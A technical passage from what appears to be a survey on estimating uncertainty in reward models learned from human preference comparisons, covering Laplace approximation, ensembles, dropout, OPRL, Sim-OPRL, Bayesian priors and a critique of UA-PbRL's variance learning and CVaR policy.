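The classical theory also assumes that the estimate is at the peak of the likelihood. In the maze tasks, Shin and colleagues trained for five passes through the first five pairs and one more pass after each new pair, so training may have stopped well before any peak. A fixed limit on the network's output can also keep a reward like C's away from the peak. In both cases, the curvature at the estimate isn't a reliable measure of how well the labels determine the reward.

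### The Laplace approximation

The nearest equivalent of the classical method is the Laplace approximation. It adds a prior, finds the peak of the posterior, and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the reward gap $\Delta_n$ with respect to the parameters, and $p_n$ the predicted probability for pair $n$. With a normal prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each parameter, the usual version of the curvature matrix is

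$$H = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(1-p_n)\,g_n g_n^\top + \lambda I .$$

The sum is the Fisher information, and the term $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible. For any two segments whose reward gap has gradient $g$, the standard error of the gap is approximately $\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g}$.

For the running example, suppose the prior on each reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The approximation gives rewards of 0.34 for A (standard error 0.83), 0.40 for B (standard error 0.09), and 1.04 for C (standard error 1.50). C still has the highest reward, but it now also has the largest standard error.

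A matrix with 31 billion entries is impractical, so a common shortcut is to treat all layers except the last as fixed. In the networks of Shin and colleagues, the last layer has 32 weights and a constant that cancels out when two segments are equally long, so the matrix would be only 32 by 32. But this shortcut ignores any uncertainty about the features that the fixed layers compute. If those features don't distinguish a bad segment from a good one that people compared often, the bad segment gets a high reward and a small standard error.

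The prior also determines the result wherever there are no labels. In this example, a segment that nobody compared and that shares no features with the others would have a standard error of 2 only because we chose 2 for the prior.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. Its members should give similar rewards where the labels determine the answer and different rewards where they don't. The spread of these rewards, such as their standard deviation or the largest gap between two members, serves as the measure of uncertainty.

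The members of the ensemble must differ. Shin and colleagues gave all seven members the same labels but different random starting weights, and found that this made the reward functions diverse enough. Another method is the bootstrap, in which each member learns from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. A label can appear several times in one member's sample and be missing from another's.

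These choices lead to different kinds of spread. Suppose each segment in the running example has its own reward, and every member starts from random rewards near 0 and trains on all 506 labels. The table shows how much of the members' initial spread remains after gradient ascent on the average log-likelihood with a step size of 1.

| Segment | Comparisons | After 100 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
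|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 78% | under 1% | 0% |
| B | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 95% | 43% | 11% |

If training stops early, the spread ranks the segments correctly, with C the most uncertain and B the least, because more comparisons move a reward away from its starting value faster. But the size of the spread also depends on how far apart the members started and how long they trained. With enough training, all members give A and B the same reward of 0.405, so the spread no longer distinguishes five comparisons from 500.

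The bootstrap comes closer to an ordinary standard error. If we resample each segment's labels separately, the predicted chance of winning has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for A and 2.2 for B, and their standard errors also differ by a factor of ten. The method fails for C because C has only one label, a win, so every resample is identical and shows no spread. If we resample all 506 labels together, C's label is missing from about 37% of the samples. Models trained on those samples leave C's reward at its starting value, which creates some spread.

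The raw spread of rewards across a neural ensemble can also be misleading, because labels determine only differences in reward. One member can give every step a reward 1 higher than another member does and still predict exactly the same preferences, yet the spread between them would be 1 everywhere. Such a shift can also hide a real disagreement. If the member with the higher rewards rates one step worse by 1 relative to the others, both members give that step the same reward and the spread there is zero. Measuring the spread of predicted preferences avoids this, as does normalising each member's rewards first.

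Ensembles of language models can take up a lot of memory. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on a small language model with about two billion parameters took up roughly 90 gigabytes. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for uncertainty-aware reward models, cites several works on ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to one shared model.

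### Dropout

Dropout needs only one network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, and was originally a way to prevent overfitting. To estimate uncertainty, the program keeps switching units off after training and passes the same segment through the network many times. Shin and colleagues applied dropout to the last layer and used 30 passes.

The spread from dropout doesn't automatically reflect the number of comparisons either. Suppose A and B each have their own units, and the program maximises the log-likelihood averaged over all the ways of switching units off. B's 500 labels contain wins and losses in the same proportion as A's five, so the function to maximise for B is 100 times the one for A. Both functions have their maximum at the same weights, so A and B get the same spread. A penalty on large weights would make the spreads differ, because a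 fixed penalty has more influence on a fit to five labels than on a fit to 500.

### Choosing the next pair

Shin and colleagues use these estimates to choose which pair a person should compare next. Their method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), starts with a few random pairs. It then repeatedly scores many candidate pairs from the recordings, has a person label the pair with the highest score, and updates the reward models.

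One way to score uncertainty is to measure disagreement among the members of an ensemble. If a fraction $p$ of the members predict that a person would prefer the first of two segments, the score is $p(1-p)$. With seven members, a four-to-three split scores 0.245 and a unanimous prediction scores 0.

The other is information gain, which measures how much the label should reduce uncertainty about the reward model. For $M$ members with predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it is

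$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $H$ is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the outcome is certain, so information gain is large when the members make confident but conflicting predictions.

For example, suppose four members predict a 52% chance for the first segment and three predict 48%. Disagreement is 0.245, the maximum for seven members, but the information gain is only 0.0008 because every member predicts close to 50%. If the four members predict 95% and the other three 5%, disagreement is still 0.245, but the information gain rises to 0.49. Information gain therefore distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a close choice. Both scores are zero if all members predict 60%, as they should for B. However, a fully trained ensemble that shares all its labels would also predict 60% for A.

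### Results for OPRL

Shin and colleagues tested the scores on five tasks where a useless reward leads to a clearly worse policy. A program labelled the pairs using the true reward. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is the performance of a policy trained with the true reward. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
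|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement did best on three of the five tasks. Random pairs did better than ensemble disagreement on the traffic task, although the researchers write in their discussion that ensemble disagreement beat random pairs on all five. Dropout beat random pairs in only one of its ten results.

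The advantage of ensembles is also less certain than these averages suggest. On the larger maze, the lead of ensemble disagreement over random pairs shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8 under an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, so much of the lead probably came from a poor run with random pairs. When Conservative Q-Learning replaced the original offline RL algorithm, ensemble disagreement did worse than random pairs on both mazes.

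Six people also labelled pairs for the larger maze. Policies trained on 15 random pairs from one person scored 119.8 on average, compared with 117.3 for pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement and 134.6 for the true reward. The ensemble couldn't retrain fast enough between questions, so each person labelled 100 pairs beforehand and the ensemble chose from those. Shin and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs carefully matters more when there are more to choose from. With all 600 labels pooled, the two methods scored practically the same (122.6 and 122.5).

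Disagreement looks better as a way to choose pairs when judged by the reward models' accuracy on new pairs. After ten rounds, ensemble disagreement gave higher accuracy than random pairs on all six tasks tested, for example 78% instead of 69% on the larger maze. Dropout disagreement also beat random pairs on all six and reached 80% on that maze, yet its policies there scored only 52.6. On the traffic task, random pairs produced the least accurate reward model and the best policy. As in the four-action example of Zhu and colleagues, average accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well the policy performs.

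### Penalty, average or bonus

OPRL uses uncertainty to collect labels. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also use it to choose the policy. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and asks people about simulated behaviour. It trains two ensembles on bootstrap samples, one for the reward and one for the environment, and works as follows:

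1. For each member of the reward ensemble, the program finds a policy that would do well if that member's rewards were correct. It penalises behaviour whose consequences the environment ensemble can't predict reliably.
2. It simulates these policies and picks the pair of trajectories on which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most.
3. An expert compares the two trajectories, and the program updates the reward ensemble.

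The questions therefore concern policies that could still be the best one. OPRL can waste labels on two segments that are both clearly bad. After the last label, Sim-OPRL gives each step a penalised reward and chooses the policy with the highest expected total. The penalised reward is

$$\hat R - \lambda_R\,u_R - \lambda_T\,u_T,$$

where $\hat R$ is the average reward over the ensemble and $u_R$ the largest gap between any two of its members. The term $u_T$ is the corresponding gap for the environment, and the factors $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_T$ set the strength of the penalties. This is a practical version of the pessimism that Zhan and colleagues analysed in theory.

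Pace and colleagues counted how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, OPRL with uncertainty-based choices needed 642 labels on average and Sim-OPRL needed 225. On the running-robot task, random pairs needed 108 labels, uncertainty-based OPRL 71 and Sim-OPRL 50. These results support using ensemble spread to choose questions, but they don't isolate the benefit of the reward penalty. The pessimism ablation in the paper's main text used a small artificial task and mainly concerned uncertainty about the environment.

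*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed set of labels from crowdworkers. Its method, DTR, trains several reward models, normalises each model's rewards and then averages them. Without normalisation, the models gave nearly the same reward to very different steps, which left the RL algorithm little to learn from. Normalising only after averaging enlarged the differences but also the errors, especially overestimates. Normalising each model first also prevents a model with unusually large rewards from dominating the average.

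DTR therefore uses an ensemble without measuring its uncertainty, since the spread affects neither the reward nor the policy. It guards against overestimated rewards by keeping the policy close to recorded trajectories with high returns, especially early in training. On nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, DTR averaged 82.9 with normalisation and 80.3 without it. Normalising the true rewards made performance clearly worse, so normalisation seems to correct a weakness of learned rewards.

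*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign of the penalty. Its agent learns online, and its planner adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the long-term value of a state, which leads the agent to try behaviour it knows little about. The paper measures uncertainty about the reward with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. Like information gain, this divergence subtracts the average entropy of the members' separate predictions from the entropy of their combined prediction. It is meant to exclude aleatoric uncertainty, which plain disagreement between members can include.

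On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2's average success rate over training was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version without any bonuses or uncertainty-based choice of pairs. The reward bonus contributed little to this gain, since removing it alone lowered the average only to 75.5%. Adding the reward bonus raised the average from 70.8% to 74.3% when the value bonus was off, but lowered it from 72.5% to 69.8% when the environment bonus was off. Choosing pairs with high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty mattered more, since the average fell to 69.3% without it.

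| Method | Use of the reward ensemble | New labels | New interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRL | Chooses recorded pairs to label | Yes | No |
| Sim-OPRL | Chooses simulated pairs to label, penalises uncertain rewards | Yes | No |
| DTR | Averages normalised rewards | No | No |
| UBP2 | Chooses pairs to label, rewards uncertainty | Yes | Yes |

Of these methods, only DTR works with a fixed set of labels, the setting that Xu and colleagues study. Sim-OPRL's penalty could also be used in that setting, because it needs only a trained ensemble.

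### Is the spread a measure of confidence in the preferences?

Xu and colleagues criticise earlier methods based on ensembles and dropout, including OPRL. They write that the connection between an ensemble and uncertainty in human preferences "remains largely unexplained", and that these methods still fit rewards by maximum likelihood and train a risk-neutral policy, which maximises the expected reward and ignores its uncertainty.

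The first objection is largely right for ensembles whose members differ only in their starting weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, training changes the weights only along the feature differences of the compared pairs, and each member keeps its random starting values in every other direction. When a finite maximum exists and training reaches it, two comparisons can reduce the spread in the members' rewards for a behaviour to zero, just as two thousand can. The spread therefore shows whether the comparisons gave any information about that behaviour's reward, but not how much.

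This still helps to find behaviour that is unlike anything people compared. The argument applies only roughly to a neural network, because its features change during training.

The connection is easier to explain for bootstrapped ensembles, since the bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result would change with different data. Bootstrapping also answers part of the second objection, because the differences between maximum-likelihood fits to different samples contain information that a single fit lacks.

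In Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, one unlucky label made action 1 look best, with a fitted reward of about 1.5, although its true reward is −0.9. If every ensemble member is trained on that label for long enough, they all make the same mistake and the spread is close to zero. If seven members are instead trained on bootstrap samples, there is a 96% chance that at least one sample omits the label. A member trained without the label gives action 1 a reward of only about 0.1 if its weights start near 0. The largest gap between members is then about 1.4, and subtracting it from the average puts action 1 below action 4, the best choice.

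The criticism of risk-neutral policies applies to OPRL, which doesn't use uncertainty when it trains the final policy, but not to Sim-OPRL, whose final policy avoids uncertain rewards.

### Does a larger spread mean a larger error?

A measure of uncertainty can rank segments correctly from least to most uncertain and still be far too large or too small. It is calibrated if its intervals contain the true reward gap between two segments as often as they should, for example 95% of the time for a 95% interval. Calibrated preference probabilities don't guarantee this, since a prediction of 60% can be right for two pairs of segments even if the reward gap is much more uncertain for one pair than for the other.

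Existing guarantees usually assume that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Pace and colleagues show that, under this assumption, their penalised reward gives a lower bound on a policy's true value. They note that the right width of the confidence sets in their theory can't be estimated, and they treat the strength of the penalty as a setting to choose. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between their theory, which assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes (statistical models with their own formula for uncertainty), and their experiments, which use ensembles of neural networks.

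A direct test would compare each segment's spread with the error in its predicted reward, which is possible in simulated tasks because the true reward is known. Shin and colleagues had the necessary data, but they report only the accuracy of predicted preferences and the quality of the policies.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Choosing pairs to label by ensemble disagreement improved accuracy more than choosing them at random in OPRL's experiments, and it reduced the number of labels needed in those of Pace and colleagues. These results suggest that the spread is related to error, although choosing by disagreement might also help simply by selecting more varied pairs. However, results for dropout policies were weak, random pairs did slightly better with individual human raters, and UBP2's reward bonus had an inconsistent effect.

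For language models, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports that ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data gave different rewards to the same responses, in tests on four sets of prompts covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It concludes that the disagreement reflects meaningful differences in what the models learned. This shows that rewards can vary considerably between training runs, which a single model would not reveal, but it does not show that the models disagree most where they are wrong. Models that share a starting point and training data can also share mistakes. If most raters preferred longer answers regardless of quality, all ten models could learn to do the same, and the spread of their rewards would not reveal the mistake.

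## How does a prior bring the number of comparisons into the reward?

A prior can work like a few extra comparisons that every segment receives before people judge anything. Two extra comparisons noticeably change the result for a segment with five real ones but barely change it for one with 500, so A and B no longer get the same reward. Newman uses a prior of this kind to stop rewards from growing without limit. Xu and colleagues build on this prior in Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based RL (UA-PbRL), their proposed remedy for rewards that carry no measure of confidence.

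### One extra win and one extra loss

Consider an average segment with a reward of 0. Before seeing any labels, Newman treats every chance between 0 and 1 that people prefer some other segment to this one as equally plausible. In the Bradley-Terry model that chance is $\sigma(R)$, so a uniform distribution over the chance implies the following density for the reward:

$$p(R) = \frac{d\,\sigma(R)}{dR} = \sigma(R)\,\sigma(-R).$$

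This is the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on 0. About 95% of it lies between −3.66 and 3.66, so it makes very large rewards implausible without ruling any out.

The first factor, $\sigma(R)$, is the probability of beating the average segment, and the second is the probability of losing to it. Multiplying the likelihood by this prior is therefore equivalent to adding to the data one win and one loss against the average segment. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, calls these "fictitious games".

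The reward at the peak of the resulting posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In the running example, the reference can play the part of the average segment, and a segment with $w$ wins in $m$ comparisons gets

$$\hat R_{\text{MAP}} = \log\frac{w+1}{m-w+1}.$$

| Segment | Real wins and losses | With the extra two | Maximum-likelihood reward | MAP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 0.405 | log(4/3) = 0.288 |
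| B | 300 and 200 | 301 and 201 | 0.405 | log(301/201) = 0.404 |
| C | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | no finite value | log 2 = 0.693 |

A loses more than a quarter of its reward, and B loses almost none. C's reward becomes finite and falls far below that of a segment that won all 200 of its comparisons, which gets log 201 = 5.30. A segment that nobody compared gets a reward of 0.

The prior also prevents divergence for whole datasets. It gives every segment one win and one loss against the average segment, so the graph of comparisons is strongly connected and a finite maximum always exists.

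The shrinkage in the table comes entirely from finding the peak on the reward scale, as Newman chose to do. This prior is flat on the scale of winning chances, so the peaks there stay at 60% for A and B and at 100% for C.

Whelan reached this prior by setting out four requirements for rating sports teams fairly. Swapping two teams, or swapping wins and losses, should not change the prior. The prior should have a finite total probability, and adding a team that has played no games should not change what the prior implies about the other teams. Several older proposals fail at least one of these requirements. Two families meet all four: independent normal distributions for the rewards, and the logistic prior with $\eta$ extra wins and $\eta$ extra losses per team. The number $\eta$ doesn't have to be 1, and one earlier author used a half.

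### Why C still ranks first

An algorithm that picks the segment with the highest MAP reward still picks C. The prior pulls rewards towards the average, more strongly where there is less evidence, but C's maximum-likelihood reward is infinite, and adding one win and one loss doesn't bring it below B's.

A stronger prior, with $\eta$ extra wins and $\eta$ extra losses for each segment, ranks B above C once $\eta$ is slightly above 2. At $\eta = 3$, the rewards are 0.18 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.29 for C. But a segment that won all three of its comparisons would then get log(6/3) = 0.69 and rank above B, so the stronger prior only raises the number of lucky labels that a bad segment needs to outrank B.

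The same applies to the 20 rarely compared segments that competed with B in the earlier example. A segment that wins four of its five comparisons has a MAP reward of log(5/2) = 0.92, still more than twice B's. The prior shrinks the overestimates, but the algorithm will usually make the same wrong choice.

Shrinkage towards the average can favour behaviour that has rarely been compared. A segment that lost 300 of 500 comparisons has a MAP reward of −0.40, while one that nobody has judged has a reward of 0. If all the well-compared segments are worse than average, a policy that maximises MAP rewards will choose one with few or no comparisons, whereas a pessimistic policy would choose a well-compared one.

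The full posterior contains the information needed for a cautious policy. Its standard deviation is 0.82 for A, 0.09 for B and 1.51 for C. Its 5th percentile is −0.99 for A, 0.26 for B and −1.24 for C, so a policy that ranked segments by this percentile would choose B. A MAP estimate keeps only the peak of the posterior, much as maximum likelihood keeps only the peak of the likelihood. UA-PbRL therefore supplements the MAP reward with a probability distribution over rewards and a policy that avoids bad outcomes under that distribution.

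### A prior with its own wins and losses

Xu and colleagues start from Newman's construction but replace the uniform distribution over the chance of winning, $\phi = \sigma(R)$, with a Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to $\phi^{\alpha-1}(1-\phi)^{\beta-1}$. On the reward scale it becomes

$$p(R) \propto \sigma(R)^{\alpha}\,\sigma(-R)^{\beta},$$

which amounts to $\alpha$ extra wins and $\beta$ extra losses against the average segment. Newman's logistic prior is the case $\alpha = \beta = 1$. In UA-PbRL each segment has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the prior can favour one segment over another before the likelihood comes in. Whelan excluded such priors because they would be unfair to sports teams. Fairness to segments isn't a concern, but the extra wins and losses have to come from somewhere.

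In UA-PbRL, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the preference labels, in a process Xu and colleagues describe as a vote. In the simplest version, meant for small environments where segments recur exactly, each win adds 1 to a segment's $\alpha$ and each loss adds 1 to its $\beta$. More votes make the Beta distribution narrower, which Xu and colleagues interpret as greater confidence. If both parameters start at 1, A ends with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3$, B with 301 and 201, and C with 2 and 1.

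These are reasonable summaries of the evidence. In fact, they describe the posterior one gets by starting from a uniform distribution and taking all the labels into account. UA-PbRL then uses this posterior as the prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the same labels, so every label counts twice:

$$\hat R = \log\frac{2w+1}{2(m-w)+1} = \log\frac{w+\tfrac12}{m-w+\tfrac12}.$$

| Estimate | A | B | C |
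|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.405 | 0.405 | no finite value |
| MAP with one extra win and loss | 0.288 | 0.404 | 0.693 |
| MAP with the count version of the Beta prior | log(7/5) = 0.336 | log(601/401) = 0.405 | log 3 = 1.10 |

The second form of the equation shows that the count version gives the same rewards as a prior that adds half a win and half a loss. C's reward rises from 0.69 to 1.10, and A's moves back towards its maximum-likelihood value. The learned prior shrinks rewards based on few comparisons less than the uninformed prior it replaces, because it pulls each reward towards the segment's own record of wins and losses instead of towards the average.

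Counting labels twice also makes the posterior too narrow. The standard error from its curvature falls from 0.76 to 0.59 for A. For B it falls from 0.091 to 0.064, as if people had made about 1,000 comparisons.

Statisticians do estimate priors from data, which is called empirical Bayes. They normally estimate one prior for many items, such as the typical spread of rewards across all segments, so a single segment's labels have little influence on its own prior. In the count version, only a segment's own labels influence its prior.

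### Learning the prior with a neural network

Recorded robot segments rarely recur, so the main version of UA-PbRL trains a neural network that takes a segment and returns its $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Xu and colleagues train it by variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. The search maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound. In its standard form, for a segment with $w$ wins and $l$ losses, it is

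$$w\,\mathbb{E}_q(\log\phi) + l\,\mathbb{E}_q\big(\log(1-\phi)\big) - \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{Beta}(1,1)\big),$$

where $q$ is the Beta distribution that the network proposes. The first two terms favour distributions under which the labels are probable, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps $q$ close to the uniform starting distribution. The maximum is exactly $\alpha = w+1$ and $\beta = l+1$. A network flexible enough to fit every segment separately would therefore reproduce the count version, including the double counting.

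A real network gives similar segments similar parameters, which could make the learned prior more useful. If C resembles many segments that people disliked, the network can give it a large $\beta$ based on evidence beyond C's single label. Xu and colleagues similarly write that neural networks can identify patterns if people compare similar trajectories more often. How much this helps depends on which segments the network treats as similar. Other uncertainty estimates for neural rewards have the same difficulty.

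The printed training objective also differs from the standard one. For a lost comparison, it subtracts the expected value of $\log\phi$ instead of adding the expected value of $\log(1-\phi)$. Read literally and summed over the labels, it depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses. A and C each have one more win than losses, so both would get $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ despite their different numbers of comparisons. For a segment with more losses than wins, the objective would have no maximum. The difference is probably a misprint, since the Beta distribution is a natural choice only with the standard likelihood.

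The number of comparisons enters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only if training sums a segment's labels and applies the divergence once per segment, and the printed formula doesn't show whether it does. If the program averages the labels, or applies the divergence again each time the segment appears, A and B get identical parameters because both won 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues list a regularizer weight of 0.1 for this network. If that weight multiplies the divergence and the labels are averaged, A and B would both have $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 5$, so the prior would still leave out the number of comparisons.

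### Updating the rewards

UA-PbRL next combines the prior with the labels. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times people preferred segment $i$ to segment $j$. Starting from some reward $R_i$, the program computes a new one:

$$R_i' = \log\frac{\dfrac{\alpha_i}{e^{R_i}+1} + \displaystyle\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}\,e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}}{\dfrac{\beta_i}{e^{R_i}+1} + \displaystyle\sum_j \frac{w_{ji}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}}.$$

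Wins are in the numerator and losses are in the denominator. A win counts more when the opponent is strong, and a loss counts more when the opponent is weak. With $\alpha_i = \beta_i = 1$, the formula is the MAP version of Newman's fast ranking algorithm.

Xu and colleagues prove that repeating the update converges to the maximum of the posterior from any starting point, whenever a maximum exists. They first set the derivative of the log-posterior to zero and rearrange it into the formula above, so a reward that the update leaves unchanged is a stationary point. They then show that updating one segment at a time never lowers the posterior. A maximum always exists when every $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ is positive, because the extra comparisons connect the graph. The maximum is also unique, because the log-posterior has only one peak.

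The theorem makes the update a reliable way to compute the MAP reward. Whatever rewards the program starts from, enough repetitions bring them to the same values. The number of comparisons affects those values but doesn't produce a spread around them.

In the running example, a single step is enough. The reference stays at 0, so every denominator in the formula is $e^{R}+1$ and cancels. What remains is

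$$R' = \log\frac{w+\alpha}{m-w+\beta},$$

which doesn't contain the starting reward. With the count version of the prior, C reaches 1.10 in one step whether it starts at −10 or at 10.

When opponents have different rewards, the result of the first step still depends partly on the starting value. Suppose a segment beats an opponent of reward 2 in one of five comparisons and an opponent of reward −2 in four of five. If we use the count version of the prior and hold both opponents' rewards fixed, about 7% of a small difference in starting rewards remains after one step. If people compare each pair 500 times with the same shares of wins, 8% remains. The extra comparisons don't reduce what remains, because multiplying the wins, the losses, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the formula unchanged. The number of comparisons cancels, as it does in the maximum-likelihood reward.

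Convergence can be much slower when all the rewards move together. On a dataset of American football plays, Newman's MAP algorithm needed about 6,000 rounds, while his maximum-likelihood version needed 15. A likely explanation is that the labels determine only differences between rewards, so the overall level depends on just two extra comparisons per team, among thousands of real ones. A program that stopped early on such data would find a spread of rewards, but much of that spread would be a shift common to all the teams. The count version of UA-PbRL has at least as many extra comparisons as real ones, so the level should settle faster.

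### What the squared loss does to the variance

The reward model in UA-PbRL is a distributional one. It is a causal transformer, a network that reads a segment's steps in order, and it predicts a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $v_t$ for the reward at each step. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws a reward for every step from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and variance, and adds the discounted rewards to get a total $R^{(0)}$.
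2. It applies the update $K$ times to get $R^{(K)}$, which should be closer to the MAP reward.
3. It changes the network to reduce the squared difference $\big(R^{(K)}-R^{(0)}\big)^2$.

Xu and colleagues intend the variance to be large where people made few comparisons, but their equations don't lead to that result. The argument below is inferred from the published formulas, which may differ from the code they released.

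Suppose $K$ is large enough to reach the MAP reward $R^\star$. If the total has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\big(R^\star - R^{(0)}\big)^2\Big) = (R^\star-\mu)^2 + v .$$

For every segment, however many comparisons it has, the loss is smallest when $\mu = R^\star$ and $v = 0$. In the running example, a model trained until it reached this minimum would give A, B and C their MAP rewards with $v = 0$, and C would rank first with apparent certainty.

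Stopping the update early slows this down but doesn't change the outcome. If a fraction $c < 1$ of the starting difference remains after $K$ steps, the target is closer to $R^\star$ than the draw was, so each training step still reduces the variance. The program also draws the opponents' rewards at random, which can make the targets vary. If those draws are independent of the segment's own draw, they add a constant to the loss and $v$ still falls to zero.

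The model could still have a useful variance during training. Suppose the program trains on a segment once for each comparison it appeared in, and each training step removes 1% of the remaining standard deviation. After one pass through the data, 95% of the initial standard deviation is left for A, less than 1% for B and 99% for C, so segments with fewer comparisons correctly keep more of it. But after 500 passes, less than 1% would be left even for C. As with ensembles that stop training early, the remaining standard deviation depends on its initial value and on how long training lasts.

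The reward model also uses dropout, which could keep some spread in the rewards. Dropout or something like it must have this effect, because the reward maps that Xu and colleagues publish for their Gridworlds show standard deviations well above zero in the risky areas. The formulas don't explain why those standard deviations should equal the uncertainty that remains given the labels.

### The authors' reply

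Xu and colleagues explain in an appendix where the variance comes from. They draw several starting rewards for each segment and compute a target from each. They acknowledge that after a fixed number of steps these targets may not precisely match the MAP solution, but regard them as "multiple distinct points within the underlying posterior" whose variance the model can learn. They add that this variance depends on the posterior's variance. Larger $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the initial belief more weight and the labels less, which brings the targets closer together.

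The extra comparisons all involve the same average opponent, and on their own they would bring any starting value to $\log(\alpha/\beta)$ in one step. The more weight they have relative to the labels, the less a target depends on its starting value.

But their effect depends on their weight relative to the labels, and a segment with more comparisons has more of both. In the example with two opponents, the trace of the starting value after one step was 7% with ten comparisons and 8% with 1,000. With the fixed prior $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the figures are 17% and 23%. In both cases, the segment with more comparisons keeps slightly more spread, although its posterior is far narrower.

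The targets are points on the way to the posterior's peak, and they aren't samples from the posterior either. Samples fall in each range of rewards with the probability the posterior assigns to it, so the variance of many samples approaches the posterior's variance. Doubling $K$, however, brings the targets closer together, although the labels and hence the posterior haven't changed. Even if the targets had the right variance, training with the squared loss would not make the model reproduce it, because that loss is lower when the model's own draws don't vary.

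A loss based on the normal distribution's log-likelihood would avoid this last problem. For a target $R^{(K)}$ it is

$$\tfrac12\log v + \frac{\big(R^{(K)}-\mu\big)^2}{2v},$$

which is smallest on average when $v$ equals the variance of the targets around their mean. The targets would then need to be real samples from the posterior. For segments compared with a single reference, the Beta distribution provides them directly. One draws a chance of winning $\phi$ from it and takes $\log(\phi/(1-\phi))$ as the reward. With the parameters that the count version learns, and without multiplying by the likelihood again, this gives the standard deviations of 0.82, 0.09 and 1.51 found above. UA-PbRL therefore already computes a measure of confidence for these segments, but the update turns it into a single reward.

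### From a reward distribution to a cautious policy

The last part of UA-PbRL trains a policy on rewards drawn from the reward model. Its critic, the network that evaluates actions, estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, whereas an ordinary offline RL algorithm estimates only the expected return. In the robot tasks, the critic represents this distribution with 32 quantiles, which are values below which given shares of the returns fall.

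The program updates the quantiles by adding a sampled reward to the discounted quantiles of the next state and moving the current state's quantiles towards the result. It also lowers the quantiles of actions that do not appear in the recordings, much as ordinary offline RL lowers their expected returns.

The policy then maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the return at a level of 10%, which is the average return over the worst tenth of cases. (The formal definition that Xu and colleagues print takes the largest value over ways of reweighting the trajectories, which for rewards would select the best tenth, but their training objective uses the worst.) For a return $Z$, the CVaR can be written as

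$$\text{CVaR}_{10\%}(Z) = \max_q\Big(q - \tfrac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\max(0,\,q-Z)\big)\Big).$$

The best threshold $q$ is the value that the policy's return falls below 10% of the time. Once $q$ is fixed, maximising the CVaR means choosing actions that minimise the average shortfall below $q$.

The threshold $q$ has to change as the agent collects rewards. If the threshold is a return of 10 and the agent has already earned 4, it needs only 6 more. The program therefore subtracts each reward from $q$, divides by the discount factor and includes the result in the state. Xu and colleagues do this because Lim and Malik had found that simply combining a distributional critic with a CVaR policy doesn't always lead to the optimal policy.

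For a normally distributed return, the 10% CVaR is the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations. Suppose the policy chooses among A, B and C, and the reward model gives each one a posterior standard deviation and a MAP reward under Newman's prior.

| Segment | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at 10% | CVaR if the standard deviation is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.82 | −1.16 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
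| C | 0.69 | 1.51 | −1.96 | 0.69 |

With correct standard deviations, the policy chooses B, the pessimistic choice, but with standard deviations of zero it chooses C. The CVaR objective makes a policy cautious about poorly known rewards only to the extent that the reward model has learned the right variance.

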